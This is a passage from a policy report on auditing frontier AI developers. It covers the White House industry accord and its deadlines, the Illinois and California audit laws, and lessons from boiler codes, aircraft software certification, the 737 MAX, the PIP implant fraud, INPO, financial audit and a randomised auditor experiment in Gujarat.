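A large buyer can make a standard compulsory for its suppliers without a new law. Companies that sell cloud services to US federal agencies, including AI services, generally need authorisation from FedRAMP, which bases its security requirements on NIST's catalogue of controls. Private companies are otherwise free to ignore the catalogue. FedRAMP covers the security of the service, not whether a model refuses harmful requests, but an agency could add a safety audit to its contracts in the same way. The requirement only works if the agency is willing to turn a supplier down, which is harder when only a few companies make the most capable models.

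Insurers have similar power. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A company whose policy has this exclusion must buy separate cover or bear the risk itself, and the insurer offering that cover can require certification first. AIUC already combines insurance for AI agents with certification to its own standard, AIUC-1.

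An insurer has little financial reason to demand extra tests that would prevent losses above the policy limit, such as those from the catastrophic risks that the Illinois law addresses. If a policy pays at most $50 million, a $1 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $50 million one.

### The White House accord

President Trump signed an accord on AI safety with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 September 2026. The vice president presented the administration's approach as working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

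The accord's four commitments, which originally had no deadlines, concern an internal safety team, an external auditor, technical safety controls and reviews by an independent board committee. On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on a schedule, which Stan sets out. By 31 December, each company is to form the team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for the controls in place, and it will aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance.

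Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that there are no penalties for missing a date. The schedule does not define a qualified auditor, name an auditing standard or set a date for finishing the work. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 30 December for a two-week review of its policy documents. Each company will also write its own "minimum internal standards".

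State law may still give the promise some force. The Illinois act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before its audit requirement. If a large developer claimed that an outside auditor had checked its safeguards when none had, the attorney general could seek a penalty. The act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and it cannot force a company to choose a good auditor.

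### Which text the law will use

Several of these deadlines will arrive before anyone is likely to have finished a full standard for auditing frontier developers.

| Date | What happens | Text available in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Six companies are due to have hired auditors | No standard named in the schedule |
| 2 December 2027 | EU duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems | EN 18286, with the other main standards unfinished |
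| 1 January 2028 | Illinois audits begin, and California's criteria for verification organisations are due | Accountants' rules, private standards and proposals |
| 1 January 2029 | California requires auditors to register | The same, plus whatever California has identified by then |

People who have to apply a law by a fixed date usually choose from existing documents. Illinois auditors will need to find something "generally accepted" by January 2028. California's agency must consider existing standards and, where practicable, align its own criteria with existing rules for auditors. The accountants' rules already have a place in AB 1405, largely because the AICPA had a finished text and a profession that used it.

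Industry groups also worry that voluntary standards could become binding in practice. The California Chamber of Commerce asked whether standards under the June version of SB 813 would become "de facto regulatory benchmarks". BSA, a software industry association, objected in August that the bill risked "prematurely privileging particular methodologies". Both had an interest in lighter regulation, but their concern is plausible, since an agency that lists one method as acceptable gives every auditor a reason to use it.

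Lawmakers can refuse an existing standard, as the European Commission did with ISO/IEC 42001. The replacement fits the law better, but it took years to write, and the EU postponed the duties for stand-alone systems by 16 months. The Illinois law has no similar arrangement for writing a new standard, so its auditors will probably have to use existing ones.

The auditors hired under the White House accord could therefore have more influence than the accord itself. By January 2028 they may have a year of contracts, methods and reports behind them. A developer in Illinois could cite that work as "best practice", and the attorney general might have little else to compare it with.

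## What safety-critical industries show

Illinois auditors will check AI systems against standards that the AI industry helped write. Engineers and inspectors have worked this way with other dangerous technologies, including boilers, aircraft software, medical implants and nuclear plants. In each case, the result depended less on the wording of the standard than on who did the checking and what they had the power to refuse.

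### Boilers

A boiler holds water well above its normal boiling point. If the shell gives way, the water flashes into steam and the boiler explodes. In 1880 this happened 170 times in the United States and killed 259 people, according to insurance records in the 1881 Scientific American article *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. By 1890 about 100,000 boilers were in service, and many owners were raising the pressure to get more work out of them. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), puts the typical pressure at 80 pounds per square inch in 1890, up from 30 in 1850.

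Insurers were the first to write rules for boilers, because they paid when boilers exploded. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866. The company, now called HSB, says its "Hartford Standards" quickly became the specifications for boiler design. But an owner who disliked the rules could go without insurance.

In March 1905 a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. The state set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published binding rules in 1908, according to ASME's *Engineering History*. ASME formed its own committee in 1911, with a chair who had sat on the Massachusetts board, and published its first boiler code in 1915. The first binding rules therefore came from a state, before the industry wrote its code.

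Manufacturers had mixed feelings about the code. Edward Meier, the ASME president who proposed it, ran a boiler company. Others objected to limits on pressure, and railroad managers wanted separate rules for locomotives. One Philadelphia engineer accused ASME of trying to sabotage his business. But the alternative was different rules in every state. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* quotes an official who had seen a boiler with 22 stamps, one for each state standard.

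Inspectors in different states could still apply a shared code differently. In December 1919, seven chief inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to set uniform qualifications for inspectors. Manufacturers could register boilers with the board and file a data report on each one. The founders worked for states that had made boiler rules law, so inspectors who found a fault had the law behind them as well as their reports.

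ASME says that 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province have since adopted parts of the code, and it calls the resulting safety record "outstanding". But ASME is not a neutral judge, and steel and welding also improved over the century. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors counted 2,087 incidents in North America in 1996, but that count includes minor failures, so it can't be compared with the 170 explosions of 1880. Still, boiler explosions no longer destroy factories every few years, and the code probably contributed to that.

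ASME also kept changing the text. Within months of the first edition, it had a procedure for answering questions about the rules. It now issues "code cases" that permit new materials and methods before the main text covers them, and publishes a new edition every two years. By 2001 the code had passed 16,000 pages.

Some of this resembles AI today, in that insurers got involved early, states acted separately, and companies asked for one rulebook. But two boiler inspectors can calculate the highest safe pressure from simple measurements and agree on the result, while no AI auditor can calculate how often a model will help with a cyberattack from its size and training method. The stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler is roughly the pressure times the radius, divided by the thickness of the plate. Suppose the radius is 30 inches, the plate is half an inch thick, the steel breaks at 55,000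 pounds per square inch, and a rule limits the stress to a fifth of that. Ignoring the seams, the highest safe pressure is 11,000 × 0.5 / 30, or about 183 pounds per square inch. If rust thins the plate to a quarter of an inch, the limit falls to about 92.

### Electrical goods

Badly made electrical wiring burned down buildings that fire insurers had covered. In 1894 William Merrill, an electrical inspector, used insurers' money to open a small laboratory in Chicago, which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). UL tested products, published its requirements and let manufacturers label goods that passed. It also sent inspectors into factories, since a manufacturer could submit a carefully made sample and then sell a cheaper version.

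The mark was voluntary at first, but local electrical codes and federal workplace rules later required tested equipment in many settings. Regulators had good reason to adopt existing standards. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop about lessons for AI standards, reports that a new federal workplace-safety rule can take 10 to 12 years.

UL's mark now appears on 22 billion products a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. They find this somewhat reassuring because it shows that enough demand can eventually produce enough qualified testers. But they add that voluntary incentives were often insufficient and that full participation usually required a legal mandate.

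UL's factory visits apply easily to AI. An auditor has to check that customers get the model that passed, just as UL checked that shops got the lamp that passed. The insurers' role is harder to apply. House fires are common enough that an insurer can tell from its own claims whether a test predicts losses, but an insurer covering AI-assisted attacks on power grids would have few claims to learn from.

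### Aircraft software

Software fails because somebody specified or wrote it badly, rather than because it rusts or bursts, so an inspector can't check it with a gauge. The aviation industry therefore created a standard for the evidence that developers must produce while they build software. RTCA, an American standards organisation, published the first edition, DO-178, in 1980. The current edition, DO-178C, which RTCA wrote with its European counterpart, EUROCAE, dates from 2011.

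DO-178C is one acceptable way to comply with aviation law, according to *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* from EASA, the EU's aviation regulator. A company can propose another way, but a company that chooses DO-178C should meet every objective for its software level.

The level depends on what would happen if the software failed. *Beyond Tradition* (Ribeiro, Silva and Aguiar, 2023) gives the number of objectives for each level.

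| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths and loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 |
| C | Major: discomfort, possible injuries, much more work for the crew | 62 |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

Levels A and C differ by only nine objectives, but the tests at Level A are much more demanding. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) describes how much of the program the tests must exercise. Suppose a program should sound a warning when the aircraft is low and its wheels are up, but the programmer has typed "or" instead of "and".

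At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. One test with a low aircraft and its wheels up does this, but the warning sounds as it should, so the test misses the mistake. At Level B, the tests must also make each decision come out both ways. The tester adds a high aircraft with its wheels down, correctly gets no warning, and still misses the mistake. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition affects the outcome by itself. The tester therefore has to try a low aircraft with its wheels down, and finds the mistake because the warning sounds when it shouldn't.

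Developers must also link each requirement, in both directions, to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. An assessor can then look for untested requirements and for code that doesn't correspond to any requirement. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes how engineering representatives, accredited by the aviation authority, review this evidence at four stages of development under the authority's oversight.

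Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier work that found no major accident linked to the use of DO-178. That is an impressive record for software that has flown for over four decades, but compliance shows only that a program meets its requirements. If those requirements are dangerous, the program can meet all 71 of the standard's objectives and still behave dangerously.

The standard has changed slowly. DO-178B was published in 1992, and DO-178C followed 19 years later. RTCA and EUROCAE did not approve work on the revision until December 2004. According to *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012), the drafters aimed to update the text "without raising the bar" and thought the existing balance between effort and confidence was about right. DO-178C is now 15 years old, and RTCA's *FAA PMC Report* (2026) lists a supplement on commercial and open-source software among the documents in progress.

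For AI, the most useful idea here is to require more evidence where a failure could do more harm. A standard could combine this with the assurance levels Brundage and colleagues propose, for instance by requiring at least AAL-2 for any model that could help with serious attacks.

The tests don't transfer to language models. A model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, so no line of code corresponds to the requirement "refuse to help with cyberattacks". A single harmless request may run nearly every statement in the program, so full coverage would prove almost nothing. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) shows that a machine-learning system can meet the objectives for Level D, which covers software whose failure would be only a nuisance, despite "major incompatibilities" with traditional development.

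### Delegated certification and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't inspect every part of every new aircraft, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. Boeing employees approved 96% of the 737 MAX's parts this way, according to Brundage and colleagues.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, based on a reading from just one of two sensors. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. On 10 March 2019, a faulty reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

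The FAA asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to review how it had certified the 737 MAX's flight controls. Most aviation authorities delegate certification work, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) treats this as compatible with safety if the authority stays involved. The FAA did not stay involved in this case. The office that supervised Boeing was short of specialists, and some of its engineers had little experience of key parts of the aircraft. The office knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

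Part of the reason is that MCAS changed during certification. Boeing first designed it for an unusual high-speed manoeuvre, then extended it to low speeds and made it more aggressive. Boeing didn't consistently update the safety assessments to match. The description of MCAS also disappeared from the draft manual for pilots, so the FAA board that decides on pilot training wasn't fully aware of the system either.

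The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which Democratic staff wrote in 2020, blames "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" as well as Boeing's own failures. Boeing had not classified MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have drawn more scrutiny. Any scheme that requires more evidence when a failure would be more severe has this weakness, because the manufacturer's first judgement about severity affects how closely everyone looks afterwards.

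The committee also found conflicts of interest among the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Business Jet Traveler reports that one of them raised concerns about MCAS inside the company in 2016 but did not tell the FAA. In an internal survey cited by Brundage and colleagues, 39% of these employees said they felt undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. A 2020 law limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections.

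The two inquiries disagree about how much to blame delegation itself. The reviewers' position seems more convincing insofar as other authorities also delegate and the aircraft they certify rarely crash. But "adequate oversight" requires engineers who understand the product as well as the manufacturer's engineers do, and an agency that could afford enough of them would have less need to delegate.

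Boeing and the FAA both said the certification of the 737 MAX had followed the rules. Christopher Hart, who chaired the international review, wrote in his cover letter that "compliance with every applicable regulation and standard does not necessarily ensure safety".

Frontier developers have more freedom than Boeing had. They write their own safety frameworks, run most of their own tests and decide what an outside assessor sees. Their employees don't act for any regulator, so they have no official duty to pass on concerns. The history of MCAS is also a warning about updates. Under American rules, Boeing could certify the MAX as a modified version of an aircraft first approved in 1967, and had to reassess only the parts that the changes affected. The reviewers found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process, but that it dealt poorly with the combined effect of many small changes.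 An AI auditor who checks only what is new in each version could miss the same kind of effect.

### Medical devices and the PIP fraud

In the European Union, private companies called notified bodies decide whether a risky medical device can go on sale, and each manufacturer chooses and pays the one that assesses its device. General quality-management standards already existed when the EU adopted its main device law in 1993. The law set broad safety requirements, and manufacturers could show they met these requirements by following harmonised standards, much as under the AI Act.

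Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants under this system. The German firm TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's design file and quality system. The file listed an approved medical silicone, but for years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel that it mixed itself.

TÜV's auditors visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance. The company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that staff hid the evidence beforehand. The auditors didn't test implants or examine PIP's purchasing records. Surgeons noticed the problem first, because their patients' implants kept rupturing. After an inspection in March 2010, the French regulator took the implants off the market. By then around 300,000 women had received them. A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013.

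Purchasing records could have exposed the fraud quite easily, since PIP was selling far more implants than it could have filled with the approved silicone it bought. Compute accounting applies the same reasoning to AI developers. But the rules did not clearly oblige TÜV to check PIP's records. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but must act once it has evidence that a device may not comply. French courts disagreed about TÜV's liability for years, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court found it negligent.

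The EU replaced the law in 2017. Notified bodies must now make unannounced visits at least once every five years and test samples of high-risk devices. They also had to apply for government approval again under stricter criteria, and many dropped out or took years to qualify. Manufacturers needed new certificates for devices that had been on sale for years. By October 2022 they had filed about 8,100 applications, and notified bodies had issued about 2,000 certificates. Hospitals feared shortages, and in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines from 2024 to 2027 or 2028, depending on the device.

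The EU had enough assessors when its checks were too lax, but too few once it made them stricter. Legislators who want demanding AI audits face that shortage from the start. If Illinois developers can't find enough qualified auditors by January 2028, the state will have to accept late audits or weak ones. The EU could postpone its deadline for devices that doctors already knew well, but a frontier model may be obsolete before an overdue audit of it begins.

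The PIP case is also the best argument against relying on a management-system certificate, because a company can keep excellent records of a process it doesn't follow. An implant is easier to audit than an AI model in that a laboratory can cut it open and identify the gel. An auditor can test the AI model that customers use, but can't yet tell what it will do by examining its internals.

### Nuclear power and INPO

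On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and shut off cooling water, and part of the reactor's core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but nobody had made sure that operators elsewhere learned from it.

A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. In December 1979 the companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already had binding rules. INPO's criteria were meant to go beyond those rules, and most of the criteria never became law.

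About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers borrowed from other companies visits each plant, watches people work and compares what it sees with INPO's criteria. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public, but the chief executives hear them in front of their peers at a private meeting. Low ratings also cost money because the industry's mutual insurer, which requires INPO membership, considers them when it sets premiums.

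In the best-known account of why this worked, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees argues that the companies policed one another because an accident at any plant could ruin them all. The public didn't distinguish between good and bad operators, and a second Three Mile Island might have closed the whole industry. Federal law also links the companies financially by requiring every reactor operator in the country to contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance. The maximum contribution is currently more than $150 million per reactor.

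It also helped that most of the companies were regional monopolies at the time, so they lost nothing by teaching one another how to run a plant, and that the NRC could close a plant, which INPO could not. INPO had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, for years without much effect. Its peer pressure worked only after the NRC shut the plant down in 1987, having learned that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

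American reactors improved. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed, because the NRC also tightened its rules and better operators bought weak plants. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO's reviews nor the NRC's inspections had caught it.

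An INPO for AI is an attractive idea, and the testing body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed would have some of INPO's features. The companies are partly exposed to each other's failures. A disaster caused by one developer's model would probably bring strict laws for all of them, and distrust of one company can spread to its competitors. Brundage and colleagues give the example of China's 2008 milk scandal, in which contaminated baby formula from one producer put consumers off all Chinese milk for at least a decade.

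But AI developers compete for the same customers. If one company's model causes a scandal, some of its users will move to a rival, which may gain in the short run. Developers also have more to lose by showing one another how they work. No law makes Anthropic pay for damage that OpenAI causes, or the reverse. Legislators could change this by requiring every large developer to contribute to damages above a certain amount, as reactor operators must. Each developer would then have a financial reason to want the others inspected properly. Without such a rule and a regulator, a club of developers would be as secretive as INPO but lack most of the pressure that made INPO useful.

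### What frontier AI has and lacks

The industries differ on four features that make a standard easier to write and enforce.

| | Known failure mechanisms | Incident data | Stable product | Body able to withhold permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers and electrical goods | Yes | Yes, from insurers and inspectors | Yes | State and local inspectors |
| Aircraft | Mostly | Yes, with mandatory reports | Mostly | FAA and its counterparts |
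| Medical devices | Mostly | Yes, but incomplete | Mostly | Notified bodies |
| Nuclear power | Mostly | Yes, shared between plants | Yes | NRC |
| Frontier AI | Partly | Only beginning | No | None before release in most cases |

Four industries are too few to prove which feature matters most, especially since all of them have had decades to acquire the features they now have. Their failures are more informative. TÜV could withhold a certificate and the FAA could refuse to approve an aircraft, but neither used that power in time because neither knew enough. A body with the power to refuse approval also needs its own way of finding out when to use it.

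AI researchers know many ways to make a model misbehave, such as rewording a refused request. They can rarely explain why a particular wording works or predict which wording will work next. A committee that set a numerical limit today would therefore base it on test results, without the kind of calculation engineers use to set a boiler's pressure limit.

Incident data is easier to get. Illinois will require large developers to report serious incidents, and METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the kind of account that aviation authorities collect routinely. Near misses are worth reporting too. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down on another flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out which switches would stop it, and the plane landed safely. The captain logged several warnings but not the use of the switches, so the next crew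 didn't learn how to stop it.

AI systems change more than any other product in the table. Boeing needed five years to certify the MAX, while an outside evaluator of a frontier model rarely gets more than a few weeks. Brundage and colleagues report that developers have updated models during an evaluation, which made the earlier results useless. Narayanan and colleagues recommend that government agencies set up procedures for retesting AI systems as they change.

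The last gap is the one legislators could close soonest. The Illinois and California laws described earlier don't require developers to get approval before releasing a model. The EU can ask developers to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model and fine developers that refuse, but only after the model is on the market. Outside evaluators have even less power, since they depend on the developer's goodwill for access. After the Ethiopian Airlines crash, the FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, until Boeing had fixed it. An auditor who found an equally serious problem in a frontier model could report it but couldn't stop the developer from selling the model.

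## Auditor independence and the lessons of financial audit

An AI auditor who can't stop a release can only issue a report, and readers will discount it if the auditor had reasons to please the developer. Accountants call an auditor independent in fact if no outside interest affects the auditor's judgment, and independent in appearance if an informed outsider would have no good reason to doubt the auditor's independence. Nobody can inspect an auditor's state of mind, so most rules ban relationships that would worry a reasonable outsider, even though some auditors in those relationships would have stayed impartial.

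### Threats to independence

The most familiar threat to an auditor's independence is that the audited company usually chooses the auditor and pays the fee. An accountant with hundreds of clients can afford to lose one, but an auditor of frontier AI developers may have only six or so possible customers, and a harsh report on one could put off the others.

Free services can also raise doubts about an auditor's independence. METR disclosed that it had accepted free model use from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but an outsider could reasonably ask whether OpenAI would be as generous after a more damaging report.

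Consulting for the same client creates another conflict. Desai gives the example of a firm that evaluates controls it helped design. If an auditor built the filter that blocks cyberattack requests, a failed test would reflect badly on the auditor too. Consulting also lets the developer pressure the auditor quietly, because cancelling a consulting contract usually doesn't attract the attention that firing an auditor does.

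People also move between auditors and the companies they audit. An auditor who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to judge it leniently, and one who has just left a developer may be judging a friend's work. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions.

Even an unpaid auditor with no career plans depends on the developer for access and often for permission to publish. An auditor that relies on invitations also has to consider whether a harsh report will stop developers from inviting it back. Financial auditors are better protected because the law requires listed companies to have an audit, and investors notice if the auditor reports that the company blocked the work.

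### McKesson & Robbins and Enron

In 1938 the treasurer of McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, discovered that part of its business didn't exist. The company's president, who called himself F. Donald Coster, was a convicted swindler named Philip Musica. Musica and his brothers had invented stocks of drugs in Canada and customers who owed money for them. About $19 million of the company's $87 million in assets was fictitious. Price Waterhouse had audited the accounts for years and found the paperwork in order. Its staff hadn't counted the drugs or written to the customers, because the profession's customs didn't require either.

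In 1939 the American Institute of Accountants told its members to do both, in the first of a series of formal statements on audit procedure. Accountants had published advisory pamphlets since 1917. In 1941 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, began to require auditors to state whether they had followed "generally accepted auditing standards", but the profession didn't adopt a general set of standards until 1948. The Illinois law on AI audits uses the same phrase, though the accountants at least had some written procedures when the SEC acted.

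Better procedures don't help much if the auditor doesn't want to find problems. In 2000 Enron, an energy company that hid debts in partnerships, paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Enron's chief accounting officer had previously worked at Andersen. In November 2001 Enron admitted overstating several years of profits by almost $600 million, and in December it filed for bankruptcy. Andersen, whose staff had shredded Enron documents, collapsed the next year.

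Enron brought in less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so a scandal could hurt the firm far more than losing the client. But the partners in Houston who handled the account depended on it heavily. An auditor's reputation therefore offers limited protection when the people making the decisions don't bear most of the loss.

American accounting firms mostly policed one another at the time. A month after Enron's bankruptcy, Andersen announced that it had passed a review by its competitor Deloitte. Congress replaced this system in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act stops auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and makes the lead partner on an audit step aside after five years. It also bars a firm from auditing a company if the company's finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. Independent directors, rather than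 managers, must hire the auditor.

The act also created the PCAOB, which registers, inspects and disciplines the auditors of listed companies. The board adopted the profession's existing standards on an interim basis, and many stayed in force for years.

### What PCAOB inspections measure

The PCAOB annually inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients, and inspects smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors pick most audits by risk and a few at random, and examine only parts of each. Part I.A of an inspection report lists audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). The deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits with such a finding.

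A company's accounts can be correct even if its audit had a deficiency. The auditor may, for example, have failed to test the company's estimate of what its unsold goods were worth, and the estimate may still have been right. Only one of 312 inspected audits led a company to restate its accounts, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026). The Center represents the audit profession, and the figure misses any errors that nobody found. Inspectors also tend to choose risky audits, so the rate can't be applied to audits in general.

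*PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the results of the 2025 inspections, which covered parts of 780 audits at 143 firms.

| Audit firms | Deficiency rate, 2024 | Deficiency rate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Four in the US (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| Six US firms in global networks, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms, inspected yearly | 52% | 18% |
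| Other US firms, inspected every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |

The Big Four's rate had risen from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. EY improved the most, from 37% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, which it attributes to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

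In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, calculates that chance alone would produce the Big Four's improvement in inspection results between 2024 and 2025 about once in 14,000 times. Something must have changed, but it could have been the inspections rather than the audits. Audit firms see a draft of their report and have 30 days to challenge it. The board can then remove findings, and the whole exchange is confidential by law. Kramer suspects that the board removed some findings, but admits that this is speculation.

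No single explanation fits the results neatly. The rate also fell sharply at smaller American firms, so favours to the Big Four can't fully explain the decline. More lenient inspections everywhere could explain the fall at smaller firms, but not the slight rise at the global networks' foreign firms. A change in which audits the inspectors picked might also have affected the figures. Regulators worldwide reported slightly more audits with findings in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. In October 2026 the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, said the board was still trying to identify what had caused its results.

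In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC, which appoints the board and approves its budget, has since replaced all but one of its members. The board's budget has fallen by 9% and its staff by about 5%, according to Ellis (2026). Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the board took 37 disciplinary actions against auditors in 2025, down from 51, and that its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million. In August 2026 the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026).

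The PCAOB is still operating, however. In November it approved a strategy to 2030 and a $350 million budget for 2027, though the budget needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

### The Gujarat experiment

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, companies still pay their own auditors. Three former SEC chairmen had asked Congress to make companies change audit firms regularly, but it declined. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives. They tested such a reform in the Indian state of Gujarat, working with the state's pollution regulator.

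Since 1996, Gujarat's more polluting factories have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution and sends a report to the regulator. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit a plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, which suggests that some auditors were not taking all the measurements.

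The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old system. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
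- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To compare the two systems, the researchers also ran surprise back-checks at some plants under the old rules. At those plants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new rules, the share of false passes was 23 percentage points lower, a reduction of about 80%.

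Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These same firms reported more honestly under the new rules, which gave them less reason to please the plant, than under the old ones. The old system's problems were therefore not simply a result of attracting dishonest firms.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit.

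Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants can choose their auditors, an auditor gains from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. Without back-checks, a well-paid auditor could take both the fee and a bribe. The researchers also raised the money for the central fund themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether industry would pay.

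### What transfers to AI audits

Central payment would be fairly easy to copy, since a developer can pay into a fund as easily as it can pay an auditor. The other parts need changes.

A technician can measure a chimney twice with the same equipment. A second team can also rerun the 300 cyberattack requests from the earlier example, but only if the developer keeps the audited version of the model available. OpenAI didn't do this with the main model in the Hugging Face incident. A standard could require developers to keep the audited version and its records until the back-checks are finished. Judgments about a company's safety culture are harder to repeat, because staff who have answered a question once may prepare a better answer for the second team.

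Checking a fifth of the readings produced enough data to rank the auditors because there were hundreds of plants, but with six developers, checking a fifth of the audits would cover about one a year. Checking part of every audit would be better. If an auditor wrongly passed a developer on ten of 50 criteria, a second team that rechecked ten criteria at random would have a 92% chance of including at least one of the errors. With only three errors, the chance would fall to about 50%.

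Random assignment also needs enough interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. Few organisations can examine a frontier model, and their skills differ, so a random draw might assign experts on deceptive behaviour to test for biological weapons risks. The assigning body could draw separately for each part of the audit from the teams qualified to do it. If only one team qualifies, the draw is pointless, but central payment and back-checks could still help.

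Accurate reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator acted on them. The fines in Illinois threaten a frontier developer much less than a power cut threatens a textile factory. Honest audits in Illinois might therefore inform readers without having much effect on how developers behave.

### Proposals for AI

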